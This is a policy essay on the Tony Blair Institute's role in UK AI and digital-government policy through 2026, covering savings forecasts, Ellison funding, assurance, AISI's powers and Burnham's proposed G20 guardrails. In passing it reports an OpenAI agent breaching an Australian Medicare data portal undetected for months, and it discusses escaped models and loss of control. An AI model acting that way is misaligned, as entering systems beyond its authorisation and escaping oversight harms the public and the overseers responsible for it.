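In a 2026 paper on energy bills, listed on its *Reimagined State* page, the Tony Blair Institute had recommended using digital ID to direct help to the households that needed it. Burnham did almost the reverse, cancelling the ID and cutting the tax for everyone. The institute's plan for services that work out what each person is owed now needs another way to match that person's records across departments. Losing digital ID matters much less for an AI emergency, because ministers do not need to identify every citizen online to deal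 with an escaped model.

### The Treasury

In 2024 the institute had asked for the chief secretary to the Treasury to take charge of digital transformation. Instead, it got a seat on a panel of outside experts advising on how to spread AI through the public sector. The chief secretary, James Murray, chaired the panel's first meeting on 25 February 2026. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury calls in private sector to help departments scale up AI use*, reports that those present included Laura Gilbert, the institute's senior director of AI, Paul Maltby of Faculty and Nicola Hodson of IBM. The institute and Faculty, which had written the May 2024 plan together, were now both advising the Treasury.

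The panel's job was to test whether departments were learning from each other's pilots, examine individual programmes and contribute to the next spending review. It could advise departments but not give them orders. It also had a weakness as a source of what Murray called "hard truths", because IBM and Faculty both sell AI services to governments.

### How much of this was the institute's doing?

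The institute had direct access to ministers and officials. For *Larry Ellison's £257m bet on Tony Blair*, Geoghegan, Bulman and Amin interviewed 29 of its current and former staff and obtained official documents. They found that Tom Westgarth worked in the small team on the Action Plan while the institute paid his salary. Blair privately told Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, that there was "no other solution to productivity". In May 2025 Kyle sent his officials the institute's early work on the National Data Library and told them to work with the institute on it.

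Another example is Gilbert, who had led the government's AI programme. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that the institute hired her and then seconded her back to her old job. Gilbert told openDemocracy (2026), which published the article, that her secondment was from the Ellison Institute of Technology, an Oxford research institute funded by Larry Ellison, and that she had gone back briefly to hand over her team. She did appear before MPs in March 2025 as the Ellison Institute's head of AI for government, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). She left DSIT after four months for her present post. The Tony Blair Institute also took on Vallance as a strategic counsellor after he stepped down as chief scientific adviser, according to The Free Mind's *Revolving doors in the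 nine circles of hell*, a hostile commentary.

Access alone doesn't show that the institute caused a decision. Stronger evidence would be a specific proposal that the institute made first, a route by which it reached ministers, and no other likely source. The closest case is NHS data. In May 2024 the institute proposed a single "front door" to NHS data and said that a body outside the NHS should host it. Geoghegan and colleagues report that the institute's health policy director later joined an official working group on data and technology for the government's ten-year NHS plan, and that the finished plan contained both ideas. Cathie Sudlow's independent review of health data is another possible source, because it recommended a national health data service in November 2024.

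The other cases are weaker. In July 2024 the institute urged ministers to make the Department for Work and Pensions an "AI exemplar", and by August 2025 the government had an AI Exemplars programme. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports on that programme. But "exemplar" is a common word in Whitehall, so the shared name may be a coincidence. The National Data Library was in Labour's manifesto, and the institute had advised Labour in opposition, so the institute may have suggested the idea or the two may simply have agreed. The AI Taskforce appeared two years after the institute proposed Mission Control, under a prime minister who had just rejected digital ID. The institute would probably not have lost digital ID, the proposal Blair has cared about longest, if it controlled British policy, as some of its critics come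 close to suggesting it does.

### Minutes saved and money saved

In the government's largest trial of an AI assistant, from October to December 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts, summarises and searches inside ordinary office software. In a survey they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, a figure that has been much repeated. That is about 6 per cent of a standard working day, whereas the institute had projected savings of a fifth of all public-sector time. The figure is self-reported, and staff who enjoy a new tool may overestimate its benefits or not count the time they spend correcting it.

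The Department for Business and Trade ran a more careful trial over the same three months, giving Copilot to 1,000 staff and using diaries and observed tasks as well as a survey. In the observed tasks, people with Copilot summarised documents faster and better than people without it, but were slower and less accurate at analysing data in spreadsheets. The evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Both trials used the models of late 2024, and today's are far better, so the spreadsheet result in particular is probably out of date. The productivity finding may last longer because it depends more on managers than on the model.

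The best evidence on savings came in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) put all efficiencies across departments and the NHS at £9.2 billion for the year. Technology and digital transformation accounted for £366 million, or 4 per cent. That category covers much besides AI, such as retiring old systems. It also omits some digital savings, because the Treasury counts redesigned digital processes and staff reductions under other headings, and because a quarter of the total has no proper breakdown. Departments supplied the figures themselves, and the National Audit Office has not audited them.

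| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Institute, May 2024, implied for 2025 | About £11.6bn | AI only, before costs |
| Treasury, reported for 2025–26 | £9.2bn | Efficiencies of every kind |
| of which technology and digital | £0.4bn | Includes savings without AI |
| Institute, July 2024, by the end of the parliament | £12bn a year | The institute's reform proposals |
| Departments' plans for 2028–29 | £13.8bn a year | Efficiencies of every kind |

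The first row is a fifth of the £58 billion a year that the institute expected from AI in full use, which is the share its timetable seems to have assumed for 2025. The rows cover slightly different parts of the public sector, but adjusting for that would not make the May forecast right. It expected AI to save more in its first year than the whole government saved by every method, including those unrelated to AI, such as new light bulbs in NHS buildings. The July forecast could still prove right. Dunton reports that departments expect a significant share of their £13.8 billion to come from digital change, including AI. For the institute to be right, nearly all of it would have to come from digital change, or large savings would have to appear outside the departments' plans.

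The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is a good test because the institute made a specific claim about it. According to TechRadar's *Former PM Blair pushes AI adoption to save UK public sector billions*, the institute said AI could save 40 per cent of DWP staff time, worth nearly £1 billion a year, and that the department should clear its backlogs within one year. In 2025–26 DWP reported £417 million of efficiencies from all causes, including about £24 million from better online services that reduced phone calls.

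The National Audit Office has found signs that AI is helping public services, but says little about how much. *DWP's approach to innovation*, published on 21 October 2026, found "indications of positive impact on customer service and productivity", including from AI that helps to keep child maintenance payments flowing. It also found that DWP applied good practice unevenly and had more to do to make staff confident about trying new things. A week earlier, the office's *Productivity improvement* presented an AI transcription tool for probation officers as a practical example for other public bodies. These tools are useful, but they fall far short of a redesign of the state.

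The government estimated that digitisation could save £45 billion a year, close to the institute's figure of £40 billion. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed the government's estimate under "hype". They said that such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants, who learn from them that over-optimism will be rewarded more than honesty.

### The institute's own explanation

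By January 2026 the institute also thought that reform was going badly. In its announcement of a new paper, *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI*, the Tony Blair Institute (2026) said that spending and staffing had grown while performance had not kept up. It blamed a model of public services that had not fundamentally changed since the early 2000s, and the lack of a "theory of reform" to replace it. Attlee's theory was universal services, Thatcher's was market discipline and Blair's was choice and competition, but Starmer had no equivalent. David Blunkett and John Reid, both former members of Blair's cabinet, wrote the paper's foreword.

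The practical half of this argument is good. The institute warned against using AI merely to "speed up paperwork in the NHS" or to add a chatbot to the benefits system, and said services should be redesigned so they no longer depend on how many staff are available. That fits the Copilot trials. If an official saves 26 minutes a day but the process stays the same, the next person in it still takes as long as before.

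The historical half is more doubtful, and somewhat convenient for an organisation that Blair chairs. A theory of reform does not replace an obsolete computer system or give ministers a figure for what they spend on technology. The committee of MPs that studied the same failure five months later pointed to money, skills, data security and the lack of a measurable plan. The institute did not list its own forecasts among the causes, and repeated that AI could save up to £40 billion a year. A later paper on the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagined State* page is closer to the committee's view. It warns, as the 2024 plan could usefully have done at the start, that AI may expose the state's dysfunctions rather than fix them if the state's data is not in order.

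### Larry Ellison's money

Critics say the institute is confident in technology because Ellison, a technology billionaire, pays for much of its work. His foundation has given or pledged £257 million since 2021, which puts the institute's funding far above that of other British think tanks. According to Geoghegan and colleagues, it had a turnover of $145.3 million in 2023, while two well-known rivals had incomes of about £4.3 million. Ellison's company, Oracle, has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022.

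The critics infer that the money shapes the advice. Former staff described joint retreats with Oracle, and one former senior adviser called the two organisations "inseparable" on technology policy. Two employees recalled that sections on risk began to disappear from their draft reports. In August 2024 the institute found "good reasons" for building new NHS health records on a system that Oracle already ran, and called using a system from Oracle's rival Palantir "a controversial option". In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that governments should unify their data, and that NHS data was too "fragmented". Two weeks later the institute also called Britain's data "fragmented" in a paper on the National Data Library.

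The institute denies all of this, and told the reporters that governments alone choose their suppliers. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, said there was "no conflict of interest" and that donations were ringfenced. Blair takes no salary from the institute. The Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, which polices paid lobbying, also investigated. Its *Summary of investigation* (2025) concluded that the institute had not carried out unregistered consultant lobbying. That finding is narrow, because the law covers only contact with ministers or the most senior officials on behalf of a paying client, and donations towards an organisation's general work fall outside it. The registrar also relied on the institute's assurances that no client had paid for such contact.

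The funding gives the institute an interest to declare and lets it afford to lend staff to a government department, but it does not prove that the advice is wrong. DSIT's reviewers and a committee of MPs, neither paid by Ellison, also found the state's data fragmented. Blair was pressing for identity cards long before the foundation's first donation in 2021, so the money did not give him that idea.

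The advice warrants the most caution where it affects suppliers: who should host the data, how easily a department could leave a supplier, and which risks it omits. The same MPs listed dependence on a few large technology companies as a barrier to reform, and thought the government "worryingly comfortable" with it.

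## Public alarm about AI in 2026 and Blair's answer to it

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using other software. The Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister judged the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

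Either OpenAI noticed the breach in June and did not tell the Australian government for about three months, or it failed to notice at the time that its own product had entered a government system. In both cases, ministers in Canberra could not respond because they did not know about the breach. By November they were planning a crackdown, which suggests that they thought their existing powers were too weak.

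The American government had more tools for overseeing AI. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine the top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to restrict what foreigners can obtain, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these interventions as licensing in practice.

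Both events were far smaller than Patel's escaped AI or bioweapon, and neither involved a rival power reacting against a deadline. As small tests of Blair's claim that leaders "wouldn't know where to begin", they gave different results. Washington knew where to begin, although it had to improvise with a power designed for something else. Australia could not begin because it did not know about the breach. Blair blamed the distance between politicians and the people who build AI, but even a minister with a doctorate in machine learning would have needed the developer to report the breach promptly.

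### What the public feared

The British public was wary of AI before the incidents of 2026. The Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk*, published in September 2025, reported an Ipsos survey of 3,727 adults in which 39 per cent saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent saw it as an opportunity. In July 2026 the institute put these figures at 45 and 16 per cent, but for society rather than the economy, so the two results do not show that opinion had worsened.

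In the Ipsos survey, 56 per cent of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, against 26 per cent of weekly users. The institute called this an "experience gap" and recommended training, public lectures, open days at AI laboratories and proper safety testing. Using AI may well reassure people, but those who distrust it are also less likely to try it, and the keenest users were younger, richer and more often male. Finding a chatbot helpful also gives people little evidence about whether a laboratory can control its next model.

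By 2026 the Tony Blair Institute was calling public hostility to AI the "techlash". Its *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership*, published on 15 July 2026, noted that hundreds of people had joined a march against AI in London in February, while the same organisers had drawn a few dozen a year earlier. It attributed this hostility to older worries about jobs, energy bills, online safety and the power of a few companies, and to doubts that governments could manage any of them. Trust was much higher in India (76 per cent), Nigeria (79 per cent) and China (68 per cent).

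In September the alarm spread to the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, said developers were "gambling with our lives". The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, then backed calls to "pace" development at the frontier. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed predictions of human extinction by 2030 and wanted to move as fast as safely possible. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, describes this "bruising fortnight" as the background to two papers the institute published on 21 September.

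### Blair's case against slowing down

Blair had already put AI at the centre of his advice to his own party. His essay of 26 May, *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future*, appeared when Starmer's leadership was in doubt and Burnham was fighting a by-election that could open the way for him to replace Starmer. In it, Blair (2026) accused Labour of an "almost infinite capacity for self-delusion" and proposed "reorganising the whole of government around the harnessing of the 21st-century technological revolution". The Irish Communist Party's *Blair's Brave New World* quotes this proposal to attack it.

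Wes Streeting, a Labour MP, replied the next day. He agreed that AI would change work and government as deeply as steam power or electricity had, but he thought Labour should shape that change and accused Blair of leaving the future to the markets (reposted by QOSHE as *Blair wants to leave our future to the markets*, 2026). The accusation is only half right about AI, because Blair wants a very active state, though mainly to adopt what private companies have built.

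In its July paper, the institute argued against moratoriums because frontier AI would advance whatever any one country decided. A country that held back would lose investment, skills and industrial capacity, and the losses would compound. The institute also thought bans didn't resolve the concerns that prompted them. Around Dublin, worries about electricity capacity and cost had led to limits on connecting new data centres to the grid, and American legislators had proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres. The institute preferred what it called "yes, and" measures. A government could allow a data centre and have it generate or store some of its own power, or cut its demand when the grid is short. It could also adopt AI and prepare retraining and tax changes before jobs disappear.

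That is a good answer to people worried about their electricity bills, but a weaker one to Coxon, whose complaint was about the models themselves. The claim that no single country can stop the transition is true of Britain, but the United States had taken two leading models out of use a month before. Doing so did not stop Anthropic's research, but it showed that the country where the main developers are based has more choice than the institute acknowledged. Restraint is also harder to describe as a knee-jerk response when the heads of two of those companies ask for a slower pace.

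Blair kept the same position in September. He wrote that AI was neither good nor bad but "simply the thing", and that countries that had failed to absorb earlier technologies had suffered "profound and compounding disadvantage". Harding (2026) reported in *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* that he also wanted AI to be central to intelligence work.

### Nuclear accidents and July 1914

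In its July paper, the institute compared AI with nuclear power rather than with July 1914. It said the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima were serious, but that public anxiety and hasty political decisions then helped to hold back nuclear power for decades, leading to higher emissions and less secure energy. It said AI "has not had an equivalent moment", but feared that governments would make the same mistake anyway.

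Patel uses one comparison to warn against being unprepared when a crisis begins, and the institute uses another to warn against excessive restriction afterwards. A government could make both mistakes, and the first makes the second more likely, because ministers with no plan, no reliable facts and a frightened public will probably choose the bluntest measure available. The nuclear comparison is therefore a reason to prepare for an AI emergency, although the institute did not use it that way.

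The nuclear comparison also gives the institute's argument about regulation less support than it would like. Nuclear power is one of the most tightly controlled industries, and reactor operators cannot opt out of inspection. In 2023 Blair and Hague themselves took the industry's international watchdog as their model for AI. Nuclear accidents, terrible as Chernobyl was, also happened at fixed sites and involved machines that could not copy themselves.

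Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. That may be realistic, but waiting for a crisis is a poor plan. The crisis of July 1914 did not make the powers cooperate, and an AI crisis would help only if governments had proposals ready to agree on.

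### How assurance would work

The institute's main proposal on safety is AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI systems to show whether they can be trusted. In the July paper, it described a market for this, with professional assessors, common standards and bodies to accredit the assessors.

Suppose a hospital wants software that decides which patients to see first. A standards body would define what such software must do and how to test it. An independent firm would test the product and audit the developer's safety practices, and an accreditation body would check that the firm was competent. The hospital would buy a certified product and know who was accountable if it failed. The institute hopes developers would then compete to be trustworthy, in a "race to the top".

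Britain has begun to build some of this. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* set out plans for a new profession with a voluntary code of ethics. A group convened with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, is to write the code and work out what information assessors need from developers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that the AI assurance sector already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government thinks it could be worth nearly £20 billion by 2030. They include Faculty, the institute's partner on the May 2024 plan, among the sector's firms, so a company that sells AI to the state might also profit from demand for checking AI.

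Assurance should work best for products with a narrow purpose, such as the hospital software. It suits frontier models less well, because people can use them for almost anything and nobody yet knows how to test them thoroughly. If developers choose and pay their own assessors, those assessors will have a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. An assessor who certifies a model also does not monitor what agents do with it afterward.

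A week after the September papers, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was asked about Coxon's warning. He said that the risks had grown, that testing was not enough and that countries must build up their defences, as Stan (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*.

### Binding rules, and an institute without powers

The Tony Blair Institute used to be readier to compel developers. Its 2023 plan for Sentinel envisaged eventual compulsory access to developers' models. By September 2024 the Labour government was drafting an AI bill, which was to make companies' voluntary safety promises binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. The institute convened academics and industry to respond. The resulting paper, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), was cautious. Its contributors included people from Anthropic,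 Microsoft and Meta, though not all contributors endorsed every point.

The paper supported a narrow bill on frontier AI that would legally require large developers to manage risks and report on them. It proposed making AISI legally independent but giving it no regulatory powers, because companies might stop trusting a body that could punish them. AISI would publish which companies were complying. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcement, and until their duties were clear, ministers might impose penalties based on AISI's evidence. Technical details, including how much access to models the state should have, would be settled later. The institute wrote that the government "must not rush", although it thought early 2025 might be an ideal time to introduce the bill.

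Some of this looks sensible now. The paper said the bill should cover incident reporting after a model's release, which is what Australia needed in June 2026. It also warned that companies often ignore voluntary codes that nobody enforces. But in its July 2026 paper, the institute wrote that AI demanded "a more capable state, not simply new regulation" and that not every country needed a comprehensive law. That paper did not mention a duty to report incidents. The institute's emphasis had moved from obligations on developers to a market in certificates.

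AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and it would take legislation to grant that power. They think AISI has done well without it, finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But they cite a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

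In this case a foreign government intervened, whereas critics of the voluntary arrangement usually worry that a company will refuse. A British law might not have helped much, since an American company facing conflicting demands from London and Washington would probably obey Washington. The 2024 paper had made a similar point about Britain's weak bargaining position. A law would still be useful if, for example, a developer were hiding an accident and had no instructions from the White House. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather AISI relied less on early access and did more to support British assurance firms and research on verification.

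### Relying on other countries' AI

The institute had considered this kind of dependence in January. In its announcement of a paper on sovereignty, the Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism "would be a mistake"* (2026), it argued that no country can be fully sovereign in AI, and that most would waste money and fall behind if they tried to build everything from chips to frontier models. It advised governments to divide their needs under three headings:

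- *Control* what is critical, such as sensitive data and essential public systems, and build up national strengths that other countries need, such as research or clean energy.
- *Steer* other areas through regulation, procurement, standards and partnerships.
- *Depend* on foreign suppliers where there is no alternative, especially for frontier models, but negotiate the terms and use several suppliers.

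This is a realistic framework for a country like Britain, and Blair makes a good argument in the foreword that countries gain leverage by becoming indispensable in some part of the industry. The events of June and September test the third heading. A government that buys from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has three suppliers, but they all answer to the same foreign government. To be properly resilient, it would also need models it could run on its own computers, even if they were less capable, and practice in switching to them. AISI's expertise ought to count as one of Britain's indispensable strengths, but it did not prevent the 17-day interruption.

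### Who would be in charge, and of what

The second September paper calls for "a stronger centre driving technological transformation across the state", according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Insights* page. This continues the argument for an AI Mission Control, which Burnham had already moved some way towards with his AI Taskforce in July.

The plan assumes that Britain has a single centre of government, but the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments run many of their own public services, including health and schools, the institute's favourite examples of what AI could improve. A unit in Downing Street could redesign hospitals in England but could only make suggestions about those in Scotland. This matters less in an emergency, because the government in London remains responsible for national security. But the four governments made many of their own decisions on restrictions during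 COVID, and an AI crisis that disrupted hospitals would again involve all of them.

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a left-of-centre think tank, objects that acceleration is not a strategy. A government can adopt AI quickly without having decided what it wants AI to do or who should benefit. The Tony Blair Institute would answer that it wants leaders to govern the transition as well as speed it up, and its July paper does ask for help for displaced workers. But it also advised governments to begin with uses that are quick, highly visible and easy to add to existing systems, to win political support for deeper reform. Those criteria are good for winning support but may not identify the services that most need to change, and the same paper warned that adding AI to broken systems exposes their weaknesses.

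The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, have called for urgent governance of AI. The institute agrees that governments need better institutions and disagrees mostly about timing and compulsion. Its 2024 advice not to rush was reasonable when few people understood the technology. Two years later, Britain still has no law giving AISI power over access.

### Burnham's "line in the sand"

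Burnham said in September that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). Blair had told Patel much the same. On 30 November Burnham went further. He told the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

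- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second guardrail would have covered the Medicare breach. The third is close to the institute's idea of assurance, applied to the companies where assurance is hardest.

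The week before, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, the institute's chosen "AI exemplar". Burnham told MPs that the attack was "enabled using AI tools", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *World at AI 'Tipping Point', UK PM Warns* (2026). His office was more cautious, saying that the attack's speed and nature suggested this but that investigations were continuing. He ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. A bill already before Parliament would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but he promised only to review whether it should also cover government services.

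Burnham shares Blair's hopes for health care and growth, and on the same day the Labour MP Liz Kendall argued for both rapid adoption and human control in *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026). But Blair worries most that a country will adopt AI too slowly and become poorer and weaker than its rivals, while Burnham worries most that developers will lose control of AI, which would threaten every country however quickly it had adopted the technology. A country can deal with slow adoption largely by itself, but preventing a loss of control requires an agreement between countries, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the compact needs both the United States and China.

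In some ways Burnham is now closer to Blair's 2023 position than Blair himself is. AISI had just briefed Burnham on the growing risks, much as Sentinel was meant to warn ministers, and he asked it to publish the letter. He is to chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and two days earlier he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the kind of contact Blair told Patel was missing. But he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, without proposing a law to make them accept it.
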